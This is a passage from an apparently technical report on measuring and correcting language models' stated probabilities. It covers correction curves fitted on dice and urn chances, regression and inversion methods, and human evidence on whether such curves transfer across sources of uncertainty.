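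Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found much worse agreement between models' bets and their stated probabilities. They asked seven models for probabilities on Metaculus questions, then had them bet on the same questions at the market's odds. A model that puts an event at 60% when the market's odds imply 45% should bet that it will happen. No model bet in the direction of its belief more than 79% of the time, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini often bet against their beliefs in most cases.

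Before this, the researchers had tested the models on an event of known chance. They gave each model $100, told it to maximise the logarithm of its wealth, and set the market probability of heads at 25% for a fair coin. The best bet is (0.50 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) of the money, or about $33, on heads. Most models could bet correctly in such settings, so a model that passes a betting test on coins can still fail a similar one on real events.

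But some of the failures may not be contradictions. The betting prompt showed the market price and told the model to form its own estimate first. Suppose a model states 43%, then sees a price of 45% in the second conversation, revises its estimate to 48% and bets on "yes". Pal and colleagues would count this as a bet against its belief, although the belief moved by only five points. Their published example prompt also contains a worked bet on "yes" and none on "no", which may have biased some models toward "yes". Each model usually bet in the same direction under two different instructions about risk, but either a steady belief or a steady bias would produce that result.

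*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models on cases from 20 datasets. Each model stated a probability and made a choice in the same response, so a change of mind between conversations can't explain a mismatch. In one case, the model decides whether to support a student who may drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the model should offer support if the probability of dropping out is at least 100/1,100, or about 9%. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their choices contradicted the probability they had stated. With step-by-step reasoning, the share fell to between 5% and 8% for three of the models.

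Showing the models the costs also shifted their directly stated probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points beyond ordinary sampling noise, although the evidence about the student was the same. If a prize has a similar effect, matching would measure a belief that the prize had helped to create.

### What a prize means to a model

A person in an economics experiment can spend the winnings, whereas a language model only reads a sentence about money. Pal and colleagues told their models that "no real money is being exchanged", and *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) uses a fictional currency made for language models. A model might choose as if it wanted the prize, imitate a typical gambler, or give the answer a careful adviser would recommend. If it imitated a person who dislikes vague odds, its switching points would be too low even if its own probability for the event were accurate.

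As with the engineer's wheel, the exact value of the prize doesn't matter, but the model has to prefer the prize to nothing and a higher chance of winning to a lower one. A researcher can check both using known chances alone:

- To test whether the model wants the prize, offer a 60% chance of $100 or a 60% chance of nothing. The model should nearly always choose the first, whatever its label and position.
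- To test whether it prefers better odds, offer urns with different shares of red balls. It should choose the fuller one even when the two shares are close.

A third test combines these by fixing one urn at 60% red, using it in place of the bill, and varying the other urn. The switching point should be 60%. If it is 55%, the format has shifted the answer, because no belief about politics is involved. Repeating the test at other fixed chances would measure the shift across the scale. But the researcher would then have to invert a new correction curve, which matching was supposed to make unnecessary.

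The remaining assumption is that the model does not prefer one kind of uncertainty to another. Researchers can test this only partly with events of known chance. They can have the model choose between bets on a die and an urn with the same chance of winning, or between a chance written as "60%" and one written as "three balls in five", but none of these pairs includes an event whose chance is unknown.

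To correct for a model's reluctance to bet on a bill, the researcher can match both the bill's passing and its failure to events of known chance. The two chances at which the model switches between bets should sum to 100%. If they are 64% and 26%, the model seems to be avoiding bets on the bill. If this avoidance lowers each by five points, the corrected values are 69% and 31%. But it might lower one by eight points and the other by two, which would give the same total.

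Passing the known-chance tests is also weak evidence that a model values anything, since it can pass by seeing that 60 is larger than 40. It can take a similar shortcut with the bill by writing down 79%, comparing that with the urn's probability, and choosing the larger number. Its switching point would then be 79%, even if it believed the probability was 90% and misstated it. Training can strengthen this shortcut. In the study of small models, the researchers trained the models to choose as their own stated probabilities implied, which made their decisions more consistent but less useful as an independent check.

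Forbidding written reasoning stops a model from using the shortcut in writing, but the model could still make the same comparison without writing it down. The most erratic choices in these experiments also came from models that had to answer immediately.

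## How is a correction curve fitted and inverted?

To fit a correction curve, a researcher asks a model for the probabilities of many events of known chance, then uses ordinary regression to find the line that best relates its reports to the true chances. The researcher inverts the curve by using that line to work back from a report to the chance that corresponds to it. Choosing suitable events and judging how far to trust a single corrected report are harder than the fitting.

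The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose chances across the whole range, for example from 2% to 98%.
2. Choose several devices, such as urns, dice, cards and spinners, and several wordings for each.
3. Ask each question many times, in a new conversation each time.
4. Fit a curve to the reports on some of the devices.
5. Check the curve on the remaining devices.
6. Invert the curve and apply it to other reports.

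The steps are the same for every kind of probability report. The examples below use stated probabilities, and their numbers are invented unless a source is named.

### Choosing the chances and the events

Chances of 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98% are about one unit apart in log-odds. The slope of the curve measures how strongly the reports respond to the chance. Because these nine chances are spread widely, they give about ten times as much information about the slope per question as 27%, 50% and 73% alone.

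The type of event determines which error the curve measures. The simplest type is a draw from a plain chance device, such as an urn with nine red balls out of ten. Strong models work out these probabilities correctly, so the curve mostly measures rounding and other habits in how they report the number.

Another option is to ask about an event whose chance is too hard to calculate without reasoning. For example, five dice total 20 or more in 2,373 of 7,776 equally likely cases, or about 31%. A model that has to answer immediately has no exact number to copy, so the question is more like a forecast. But the error then includes bad arithmetic as well as any reporting distortion, as with the small model Gemma's dice answers.

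The researcher can also describe a partial sample. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, and a computer chose the number of red ones at random from 0 to 100. Someone draws ten balls without putting them back, and seven are red. The chance that the next ball is red is (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 67%. The model has to work from incomplete evidence, as it does when forecasting a vote. The researcher has to state in the prompt how the urn was filled, because otherwise 70% is as defensible as 67%.

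Errors on such questions can come from weighing the evidence badly. In *Dissecting Bayes*, people estimated probabilities from samples of 5 or 30 points and systematically overestimated the probability that a value would fall in a small or medium interval. A curve fitted to their answers would combine that misjudgment with any distortion in how they reported their estimates.

Fitting a separate curve to each type of event therefore makes sense. If the reports are accurate for plain urns but compressed for the five dice and the partial sample, the compression probably arises before the model has a number to report. If all three curves show the same compression, a reporting distortion is the simplest explanation.

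### The straight line in log-odds

The usual starting point is a straight line on the log-odds scale:

logit(r) = a + b logit(p),

where logit means log-odds, p is the true chance and r is the report. The slope b measures how strongly the report responds to the chance. A slope below 1 compresses reports toward the middle, and a slope above 1 makes them too extreme. The constant a pushes every report up or down.

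Suppose a fit gives a = 0 and b = 0.6. A chance of 90% has log-odds of 2.20. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 1.32, and converting back gives a report of 79%. To correct a report, the researcher solves the equation for p:

logit(p) = (logit(r) − a)/b.

The log-odds of 79% are 1.32, and 1.32/0.6 is 2.20, so the corrected probability is 90%. This is the correction in the report's opening example.

*Dissecting Bayes* gives another form of the same line, from Zhang and Maloney, in which a = (1 − b) logit(p₀) and p₀ is the chance at which the report equals the chance. When a is 0, p₀ is 50%.

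Psychologists use this line because it often describes people's reports well. *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty* fitted it to the reports of 22 people, who estimated a relative frequency they had just seen on a screen. Most overestimated small frequencies and underestimated large ones, but a few did the opposite. The same equation covers both patterns with different slopes, so correcting everyone with an average slope would have made those few people's reports worse.

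A straight line is still an assumption about shape. The Bayesian Sampler formula from the earlier section on stated probabilities, with N = 5 and β = 1, also turns a 90% chance into a 79% report. The two curves are close in the middle of the scale but very different near the end:

| True chance | Report under the line with b = 0.6 | Average report under the Bayesian Sampler |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
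| 70% | 62% | 64% |
| 90% | 79% | 79% |
| 99% | 94% | 85% |

These curves are hard to tell apart using only chances from 10% to 90%. But a report of 85% corresponds to a chance of 95% under the line and 99% under the Bayesian Sampler. A report of 94% corresponds to a chance of 99% under the line, while the Bayesian Sampler's average report never goes above 86%. These differences are a good reason to test extreme chances and to avoid correcting reports outside the range the test questions produced.

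The line can also fail because the curve flattens at its ends. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) describes the Bounded Log-Odds model of human judgment, which sets any log-odds beyond a lower or upper limit to that limit and then adds noise. The curve can't be inverted beyond either limit, just as it can't be inverted on the flat stretch around 50% in people's reports.

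### Platt scaling and monotone regression

Platt scaling, the method for recalibrating forecasts on resolved questions, can use the same kind of line in the opposite direction, to predict whether an event happened from the log-odds of the forecast. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, shows that multiplying the log-odds of pooled forecasts by a constant, a common way to make them more extreme, is a special case of Platt scaling in which the shift is zero.

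Because the line uses log-odds, setting a = 0 and b = 1 leaves every probability unchanged. Platt's original method instead applies an S-shaped curve directly to a program's score. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017) point out in *Beta calibration* that no such curve leaves every probability unchanged, so the method can spoil forecasts that were already calibrated. The inverse of a line in log-odds is also a line in log-odds, with slope 1/b and constant −a/b.

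A curve fitted with only a slope and no constant can never correct a report above 50% to below 50%. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) shows how much error this can leave. Some small models stated very high confidence in their answers but were right about as often as if they had guessed. For Gemma3-1B on one set of questions, the calibration error was 0.687 before correction, 0.262 with only a slope, and 0.030 with both a slope and a constant.

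That last figure looks excellent because the correction mostly replaced high confidence with a number close to the model's overall accuracy. Models of this size could hardly tell their right answers from their wrong ones. With known-chance events, the same problem would show up as a slope near zero.

Monotone regression, also called isotonic regression, requires only that the fitted reports never fall as the chance rises, not that they follow a straight line. Suppose the average reports for chances of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% are 58%, 66%, 64% and 79%. The reports for 70% and 80% are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average, 65%. The fitted curve follows the data closely, but a report of 65% could now correspond to any chance from 70% to 80%.

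Kull and colleagues write that, in ordinary recalibration, isotonic regression can fit shapes that a simple curve can't but is prone to overfitting small datasets. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), which studied answers to mathematics questions, isotonic regression often reduced the calibration error most. But across the 22 combinations of model and task in *Provable Limits*, it merged an average of 20 confidence levels into about five, and sometimes into one, while Platt scaling kept every level distinct.

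Overfitting is less of a concern with dice because a researcher can generate as many questions as needed. The distinctions lost in a monotone fit matter more, since the curve has to be inverted. A reasonable approach is to fit both a line and a monotone curve and plot them together. If the monotone fit stays close to the line, the line is preferable because it is easier to invert. If the two differ clearly in some range, the line is the wrong shape there.

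A line in log-odds also can't treat high and low reports differently except by shifting them all. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) found that language models were overconfident mainly in forecasts that something would happen. An asymmetric rule aimed at this error beat Platt scaling on two sets of forecasting questions, even when the Platt line was fitted to the test questions. The advantage was small on one set, where the rule's mean squared error was 0.201 and Platt scaling's was 0.203.

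### Several devices and a test on new ones

Dixon fitted a straight-line map from phrase probabilities to exact ones on 240 simulated scenarios, measured each scenario five times, and tested the map on 100 others. In both models, differences between repeats accounted for less than 2% of the squared error, and the rest was the same in every repeat.

The repeats were bound to be similar, because Dixon used settings that make a model's output as predictable as possible. But repetition can't remove an error caused by the kind of question asked. If a model always gives low answers for spinners, its average over a thousand spinner questions will also be low.

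In the same study, paraphrasing the prompt left the corrected probabilities within a preset margin in 94% of cases for one model and all cases for the other. Moving the evidence ahead of the definitions of the possible states reduced these shares to 71% and 81%. The researcher therefore needs to vary the order of the information as well as the wording.

These differences can go into the fit. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) recalibrates forecasts on questions from nine sources, using one shared slope and a separate offset for each source. A penalty keeps the offsets small unless the data support larger ones. The same equation works with devices in place of sources:

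logit(r) = a + (offset for the device) + b logit(p).

The slope may vary too. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020), a study of how people read charts, used a model of this kind in which the slope depended on the type of chart, with further terms for differences between participants and a second equation for the spread of responses. If a language model's slope is 0.9 for urns and 0.5 for cards, no single curve fits both, and it is not obvious which curve to use for the parliamentary bill.

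The test should leave out whole devices. For example, the researcher can fit the curve on urns and cards and then correct the reports on dice and spinners. Leaving out single questions is too easy a test, because near-copies remain in the data used for fitting. *Agentic Forecasting* warns of this problem in its own results, where forecasts made on other dates for the same question could stay in the training data.

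The corrected reports should be closer to the true chances than the raw reports, but a lower average error doesn't mean the reports have become more informative. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) fitted a log-odds line on half the cases in each subject area and applied it to the other half. The mean squared error of four untrained models fell by 0.077 to 0.102, but their ability to rank the cases hardly changed. A rising curve keeps reports in the same order, so it can't correct cases that the model ranked wrongly.

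### Inversion magnifies noise

Dividing by a slope below 1 amplifies the noise in a report along with the signal. Suppose a model's reports on the same chance have a standard deviation of 0.3 in log-odds. With a slope of b = 0.6, the corrected values have a standard deviation of 0.3/0.6, or 0.5.

For a chance of 90%, or log-odds of 2.20, about 95% of the corrected values fall within 1.96 × 0.5 = 0.98 of the right log-odds. That is a range of 1.22 to 3.18, or about 77% to 96% in probability. The correction is right on average in log-odds, but a single corrected report could still fall at either end of this range.

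A flatter curve makes the correction much less precise. If b were 0.2, the standard deviation would grow from 0.3 to 1.5, and the range would run from 32% to 99%. Such a slope might be easy to measure with enough dice questions, but it would be nearly useless for correcting a single report. Dixon proves more generally that the possible error in the recovered log-odds is inversely proportional to how strongly the model's output responds to the true probability.

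Averaging reports reduces noise if the noise is independent across them. With 25 reports on the same event, the standard deviation after correction falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the range around 90% narrows to between 88% and 92%. Averaging does not reduce errors that all 25 reports share, such as the effect of a particular wording.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tested a similar amount of stretching on real forecasts by language models. It multiplied their log-odds by √3, or about 1.73, while inverting a slope of 0.6 multiplies them by 1.67. The squared error in the sums for events and their complements rose by 61%, but errors in larger sets of exclusive outcomes fell by 5%. The overall mean squared error of the forecasts rose by 1.7%. Because √3 was a fixed convention and not based on a slope measured for these models, the test is better evidence of the harm from stretching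 forecasts than of the value of a fitted curve.

### The direction problem

The average report for events with a given chance is a different quantity from the average chance of events that receive a given report. A researcher who confuses the two can find a distortion where none exists.

Suppose a model has no systematic distortion, so a = 0 and b = 1, but its reports are noisy. The log-odds of the true chances follow a bell curve centred on zero with a variance of 1, and the noise in the reports also has a variance of 1. The model reports 88%, which has log-odds of 2.

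There are two ways to get this report. The chance may really be about 88%, with little noise, or it may be closer to 50%, with noise that happened to push the report up. Moderate chances are more common in this set, so the second explanation deserves a lot of weight. The best estimate multiplies the log-odds of the report by

(variance of the chances)/(variance of the chances + variance of the noise) = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.

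A report of 88% has natural log odds of about 2. Half of that is 1, so the report indicates a chance of about 73%, even though the correction curve is the identity and would leave the report at 88%.

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, used this effect to explain a contradiction in research on human judgment. Some psychologists grouped people's answers by the objective probability and found the answers too cautious. Others grouped answers by the stated probability, checked how often people were right, and found people overconfident. Erev and colleagues reanalysed three studies and obtained both results from the same data.

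The invented model shows both patterns too. Events with a true chance of 88% get an average report of about 84%, which looks underconfident. Events that get a report of 88% have an average chance of about 71%, which looks overconfident. (These averages use percentages rather than log-odds, which is why they differ slightly from the 88% and 73% above.)

Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000), in *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges*, write the theory as R = g(X, E), where the report R rises with the person's underlying confidence X, and E is random error. This error can enter while the person forms an opinion or while they turn it into a number. They note that it contributes to apparent overconfidence but may not cause all of it. The explanation is disputed, and *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* (2000) critiques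 Erev and colleagues on this point.

Anyone who calibrates an instrument faces the same choice. As *A Dynamic Approach to Linear Statistical Calibration* (2014) recounts, Eisenhart proposed in 1939 fitting a line that predicts the readings from the true values, then inverting it. In 1967 Krutchkoff proposed predicting the true values from the readings, which requires no inversion, and found a lower mean squared error in simulations. Critics objected that his method is biased.

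*A Model-Based Approach to Climate Reconstruction Using Tree-Ring Data* (2015) explains that Krutchkoff's method pulls each estimate toward the average of the values used for calibration, which reduces the mean squared error only if the unknown value is close to that average. *A Statistical Perspective on Inverse and Inverse Regression Problems* (2017) similarly cites a proof that Krutchkoff's estimate is best under a particular prior belief about the unknown value.

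When calibrating with dice, the researcher chooses the chances. Suppose b = 0.6, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, and the report is 79%. Inverting the line gives 90%. Fitting chances to reports gives 85% if the log-odds of the chosen chances have a variance of 1, and 89% if they have a variance of 4. The bill's prospects don't depend on which urns the researcher used, so inverting the line is the better starting point.

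That leaves out how common different probabilities are among political questions. A researcher who has evidence about this can then pull the estimate toward typical values for such questions. This matters less when there is less noise. In the example with equal variances, averaging nine independent reports would raise the multiplier from 1/2 to 9/10, and an average report of 88% (taken in log-odds) would point to 86% instead of 73%.

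### How much data each method needs

For 100 resolved events with a 70% chance each, the standard error of the share that happens is 4.6 percentage points.

When the chance of a draw from an urn is known to be 70%, the only noise is in the reports. A standard deviation of 0.3 in log-odds is about six percentage points near 70%, so the average of 100 independent reports has a standard error of about 0.6 points. It would take about 5,300 resolved events to reach the same precision.

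The advantage depends on using several devices. Suppose each device also shifts the model's reports by its own amount, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in log-odds. The table gives the standard error of the average report when 100 questions are divided among devices in different ways.

| Devices | Reports per device | Standard error near 70% (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 20 | 2.0 |
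| 20 | 5 | 1.1 |

With a single device, 100 reports are hardly better than 100 resolved events. When the number of questions is limited, adding devices is better than repeating the same question.

Fitting a curve to resolved events also takes less data than the 4.6-point error suggests, because Platt scaling fits a single line to events from all forecast levels. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, 50 examples were enough for a substantial improvement. Using known chances therefore saves the most data when almost no outcomes are available.

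### Round numbers and reports of 50%

Stated probabilities tend to cluster on a few round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, how confident they were in their answers to questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its reports, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. These reports were about the models' own answers, but the same clustering would affect a correction curve.

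Inversion widens the gaps between round numbers. If a model rounds to the nearest ten and b = 0.6, a report of 80% could correspond to any chance from 86% to 95%. Repeating the question helps if the model sometimes writes 70% and sometimes 80%, because the average then falls between them, but it can't recover the lost detail if the model writes 80% every time.

Reports of exactly 0% or 100% need separate treatment because their log-odds are infinite. Researchers often replace 100% with a number just below it, but if such reports are common, the choice of number can change the slope, since the log-odds are 5.3 at 99.5% and 6.9 at 99.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 for 68% of its answers in Dai and Wang's study, and only 79% of those answers were right. It is safer to treat a report of 100% as "at least 99.5%" and use a regression method that accepts such limits.

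Asking for confidence on a coarser scale may help. Dai and Wang found that confidence reported from 0 to 20 separated right from wrong answers better than confidence reported from 0 to 100, after adjusting for each model's accuracy. The gain was small for GPT-5.2, whose score on this measure rose from 0.92 to 0.95. A curve fitted on one scale may not hold on the other, so the dice questions and the forecasts should use the same scale.

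Too many reports of 50% cause a different problem. People chose 50% to guarantee a payoff, but a model might give it as a stock answer when it is unsure. Suppose a model reports 50% a quarter of the time, whatever the event's chance, and otherwise follows a line with b = 0.8. Its average log-odds then have a slope of 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

Using that average slope makes the ordinary reports worse. For a 90% chance, the model's ordinary report is 85%, and dividing its log-odds by 0.6 gives 95%. Dividing by 0.8 gives the correct 90%. The reports of 50% contain no information about the chance, and they stay at 50% under either slope. The researcher should look at the individual reports before averaging them, count the stock answers separately, and fit the line to the rest. The researcher should then leave a forecast of exactly 50% uncorrected, and can ask again in another wording.

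### Events and complements that don't sum to one

A model may report 55% for an event and 51% for its complement, a total of 106%. If the researcher corrects each report separately with b = 0.6, they become 58% and 52%, and the total grows to 110%.

Asking about both sides can reveal where the excess comes from. Under the straight-line model, an event with chance p and its complement have reports with log-odds of

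a + b logit(p) and a − b logit(p).

Adding a + b logit(p) and a − b logit(p) gives 2a, and half their difference is b logit(p). If the sum is about the same for every pair, the model's reports lean consistently high or low, and the researcher can remove this bias. If the sum varies widely between pairs, most of the excess is noise or depends on the question.

In the example, the log-odds are 0.20 and 0.04, and half their difference is 0.08. Dividing by 0.6 gives log-odds of 0.13, which correspond to 53% for the event and 47% for its complement. The two now sum to 100%, and the calculation doesn't require the value of a.

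This works for the parliamentary bill as well as for an urn, since the researcher can ask both how likely the bill is to pass and how likely it is to fail. But the researcher can't estimate the slope b from this pair, because the sum is 2a whatever b is. Estimating b requires events whose chances the researcher already knows.

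## What must be true for a curve fitted on dice to hold for unknown events?

A curve fitted on dice holds for unknown events only if the model turns its beliefs into reports in the same way for both. People meet this condition only in part. Even when a model meets it, the correction recovers the model's belief, which may be further from the truth than the original report.

### Belief error and reporting distortion

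Let q be the frequency with which some kind of event happens, b the model's belief about such an event, and r its report. Then

b = g(q) and r = f(b).

The function g describes error in the model's beliefs, and f describes distortion in how it reports them. In a dice question, the prompt fixes the chance c. If the model believes what the prompt implies, then b = c, and comparing r with c shows f. Inverting f then recovers b from any other report. The dice data contain no information about g for politics or medicine, so inverting f does not correct belief errors in those areas.

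Suppose f multiplies log-odds by 0.6, like the line in the previous section, and the model is overconfident about politics, so that g multiplies log-odds by 1.8. For political events that happen 70% of the time:

- The frequency has log-odds of 0.85.
- The belief has log-odds of 1.8 × 0.85 = 1.53, which is 82%.
- The report has log-odds of 0.6 × 1.53 = 0.92, which is 71%.

The two errors almost cancel, so the raw report is off by one percentage point. The dice correction divides the log-odds by 0.6 and returns 82%, which is off by 12 points. This correctly recovers the model's belief, but the raw report is the better forecast. For events that happen 90% of the time, the report would be 91% and the corrected figure 98%.

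The correction helps only if the model's overconfidence is below a certain limit. When f has a slope of 0.6, the correction brings reports closer to the observed frequencies (in log-odds) as long as g multiplies the log-odds by less than 1.25. At exactly 1.25, the raw reports have a slope of 0.75 and the corrected ones a slope of 1.25, which are equally far from 1. In general, the limit is 2/(1 + k), where k is the slope of f and is below 1. If f compresses only slightly, with a slope of 0.9, the limit is about 1.05, so even mild overconfidence makes the correction harmful. The correction always helps if the model is underconfident.

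Resolved political questions can't separate the two errors either, because they show only the product, 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08. A model with perfect beliefs and a reporting slope of 1.08 would produce the same data. Dice questions give the reporting slope of 0.6, and dividing 1.08 by 0.6 gives the belief slope of 1.8. This could help a developer tell whether a model's beliefs or its reports need fixing. But the division is valid only if the 0.6 measured on dice also applies to politics.

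That depends on five assumptions:

1. On dice questions, the model's belief equals the chance.
2. The same f applies to every kind of uncertainty.
3. The reports are about equally noisy for dice and for unknown events.
4. Wording and context don't change f.
5. The model reports as sincerely when nobody can check the answer as when somebody can.

### Does the model believe the chance?

If a model's belief about the dice is wrong, the curve combines that error with the reporting error, and the correction goes too far. Suppose a model multiplies the log-odds by 0.75 when it works out the chance of a dice event, and by 0.8 when it reports any probability. The dice data then show a slope of 0.6. If the model believes a bill has an 80% chance of passing, it reports 75%, which the researcher corrects to 86%.

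Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, face a similar problem in deciding when something inside a model counts as a belief. They propose starting with questions whose answers the researcher knows and can expect the model to know too, just as someone interpreting an unknown language starts with whether it is raining before moving on to monetary policy. A plain urn is a good starting point because strong models work out its chances correctly, so the researcher can safely assume they know the answer. The small model Gemma, however, got many dice chances wrong, and the errors apparently arose before it wrote anything.

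In a footnote, Herrmann and Levinstein suggest adding a calibration test that uses claims no model could settle, such as that the Milky Way has an even number of stars. Symmetry makes 50% the reasonable answer, but the uncertainty comes from missing knowledge rather than a random device. A report of 50% would show only that f has no upward or downward shift, because a log-odds line without a shift maps 50% to 50% whatever its slope. A researcher could measure the slope by asking for the probability that the number of stars is divisible by ten, though a capable model would calculate 10% by division, as it does with urns.

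### Known and unknown urns

Most of the evidence on whether one f covers all kinds of uncertainty comes from people making bets. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two boxes, one with 50 red and 50 green balls and the other with 100 red and green balls in unknown proportion. You name a colour, draw a ball, and win a prize if you were right. People tend to prefer the first box whichever colour they name, even though they don't favour either colour within a box. Their beliefs about the chances can't explain this, because red and green can't both have a chance below 50% in the second box. People must be treating equal probabilities differently depending on where the uncertainty comes from, which is called source dependence.

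*The Rich Domain of Uncertainty* (Abdellaoui, Baillon and colleagues, 2010) fitted a separate curve for each source of uncertainty. In the first experiment, 67 students bet on two urns of eight balls. The known urn held one ball of each of eight colours. The unknown urn held eight balls of those colours, but some colours could be missing and others repeated. A typical bet paid €25 if the ball had one of three named colours. The students chose between each bet and a rising series of sure payments, knowing that one of their choices would count for real.

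The sure payment at which a student switched, adjusted for the student's utility for money, shows how much weight the chance had in the decision. The students' choices showed no general preference among the unknown urn's colours, so three winning colours should mean a belief of 3/8 for either urn. The table gives the median weights. Its last column shows the belief a researcher would infer by fitting the curve on the known urn, with straight lines between the medians, and using it to interpret bets on the unknown urn.

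| Winning colours | Belief | Weight, known urn | Weight, unknown urn | Belief inferred for the unknown urn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 13% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 13% |
| 2 of 8 | 25% | 0.31 | 0.27 | 21% |
| 4 of 8 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6 of 8 | 75% | 0.75 | 0.68 | 67% |
| 7 of 8 | 88% | 0.94 | 0.82 | 80% |

The transfer error reaches eight percentage points and is largest for likely events. Results for the two urns differed significantly only when there were more than four winning colours. This was an easy case, since the urns differed only in whether the students knew the contents.

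### Stock prices and the weather

The second experiment used sources of uncertainty from outside the laboratory. The 62 students bet on the French stock index, the temperature in Paris and the temperature in a remote country, all for a day about three months ahead. Abdellaoui and colleagues inferred each student's beliefs without asking for a number. If a student is equally willing to bet that Paris will be warmer or colder than 21 degrees, each outcome has a probability of 50% for that student. Splitting the colder range in the same way gives two events with 25% each, and so on. The researchers then measured the weights for these events as before.

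They summarised each curve with two numbers. Insensitivity is one minus the slope of the straight line that best fits the weights, so a high value means a flat curve. Pessimism measures how low the line is overall. For the students who could win real money, the group averages were:

| Source | Insensitivity | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| Known chances | 0.30 | −0.11 |
| French stock index | 0.41 | 0.05 |
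| Paris temperature | 0.39 | −0.01 |
| Foreign temperature | 0.29 | 0.06 |

The students were significantly more pessimistic about all three natural sources than about known chances. The differences in insensitivity were not significant. The slope may therefore transfer better than the height of the curve, but this analysis included only 29 students and could easily have missed a real difference in slope.

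A person's curve for known chances also predicted their other curves fairly well. The correlation between pessimism for known chances and pessimism for each natural source was between 0.78 and 0.86. For sensitivity, which a slope correction depends on, the correlation was between 0.50 and 0.72. I read this as partial support for transfer in people, since someone with a flat curve for lotteries probably also has a flat curve for the weather, though not an identical one.

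With hypothetical prizes, the differences between sources were no longer significant, but the choices were also noisier, which makes a real difference harder to detect. The result is therefore weak evidence that the source doesn't matter for language models, whose prizes are always hypothetical.

### Betting on what you know

People don't always avoid bets with unknown chances. In *Preference and Belief*, Heath and Tversky (1991) argued that people prefer to bet on their own judgment when they feel competent and on a lottery when they don't.

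Their first experiment asked students general-knowledge questions with four possible answers. The students gave their confidence in each answer, then chose between betting on it and betting on a lottery with the same chance of winning. Those who played for money bet on their own answer in 29% of choices when their confidence was 50% or less, and in 55% when it was 75% or more. In a repeat of the experiment, students who were 75% confident still bet on their answer in most choices when the lottery's chance of winning was six percentage points higher. Matching the beliefs to lotteries would therefore have put many of them above 81%, although the students had said 75% and were right less often than that.

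Confidence and knowledge rise together in such questions, so Heath and Tversky separated them in another experiment. They recruited 23 students who considered themselves strong in politics and weak in football, or the reverse. The students predicted 20 contests in each subject and gave a probability for each. They then ranked sets of three bets by preference. The bets in each set had the same stated probability, with one from the student's strong subject, one from their weak subject and one on drawing a numbered chip from a box. The average ranks were 1.64 for the strong subject, 2.12 for the chip and 2.23 for the weak subject. Bets on the strong subject won 60% of the time, compared with 64% for the weak subject and 69% for the chip.

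Heath and Tversky explain the pattern by credit and blame. Experts can take credit for a win and call a loss an upset, while novices get little credit for a lucky guess. Whether the event has already happened can also matter. When offered $5 for correctly guessing whether a random stock rose or fell, 67% of 184 people preferred to guess tomorrow's movement rather than yesterday's, which was already settled but unknown to them.

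Their account competes with the older idea that people just dislike vague odds. Klein, Cerully and colleagues (2010) ran three experiments to separate the two and found independent effects of both. Whichever is stronger, the distortion depends on something other than the probability, so a correction curve fitted on dice would be too pessimistic for some subjects and too optimistic for others.

Training could leave a similar pattern in a language model, even though the model has no obvious stake in credit or blame. For instance, if the people rating its answers penalized confident mistakes about medicine more than those about geography, the model would hedge more on medicine at the same level of belief.

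### The case for a common curve

The best human evidence for transfer comes from the two-stage model of Fox and Tversky (1998), in *A Belief-Based Account of Decision Under Uncertainty*. In the first stage a person judges the probability of an event, and in the second the person weights that probability just as they would weight a known chance. As Fox and Tversky write it,

W(A) = w(P(A)),

where P(A) is the judged probability, w is the weighting function taken from bets on known chances, and W(A) is the weight of the event in the decision. For example, if someone judges a team's chance at 40% and gives a 40% lottery a weight of 0.37, a bet on the team should also have a weight of 0.37. Fox and Tversky tested the model on the 1995 professional basketball playoffs and on a simulated economy, and the results were consistent with it. *Nonlinear Decision Weights in Choice Under Uncertainty* makes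 the same split between judging an event and weighting the judgment.

The two-stage model can use one weighting function where Abdellaoui and colleagues needed several, partly because it defines belief differently. Its judged probabilities needn't sum to one. Suppose a fan gives each of four evenly matched teams a 30% chance of the title, for a total of 120%. The two-stage model treats the 30% as the belief and attributes the excess to g. The source method requires beliefs to sum to one, so it would set each belief at 25% and attribute the excess to the curve for basketball. The bets are the same in both accounts, so whether f is common across sources depends partly on where the researcher draws the line between believing and reporting.

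That can't be the whole answer, because Heath and Tversky held the judged probability fixed and people's bets still varied with the subject.

The two-stage model takes the probability a person states as their belief and corrects their bets, whereas the dice procedure corrects the stated probability itself. The playoffs study therefore supports using known chances to interpret a language model's choices between bets, but it provides little evidence about whether known chances can correct the model's stated probabilities. The evidence against a common f has the same limitation, because source functions describe willingness to bet. Someone who dislikes the unknown urn may still say "50%" when asked for the chance of red.

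### A separate curve for each source

An obvious alternative is to fit a separate curve to each source. Gutierrez and Kemel (2024), in *Measuring natural source dependence*, partly do this by estimating a function that converts probabilities for one source into equivalent probabilities for another. If the function leaves the probabilities unchanged, people treat the two sources the same way. They applied it to three datasets, each with a local and a foreign source. On average, people preferred to bet on the familiar local source, but a substantial share preferred the foreign one.

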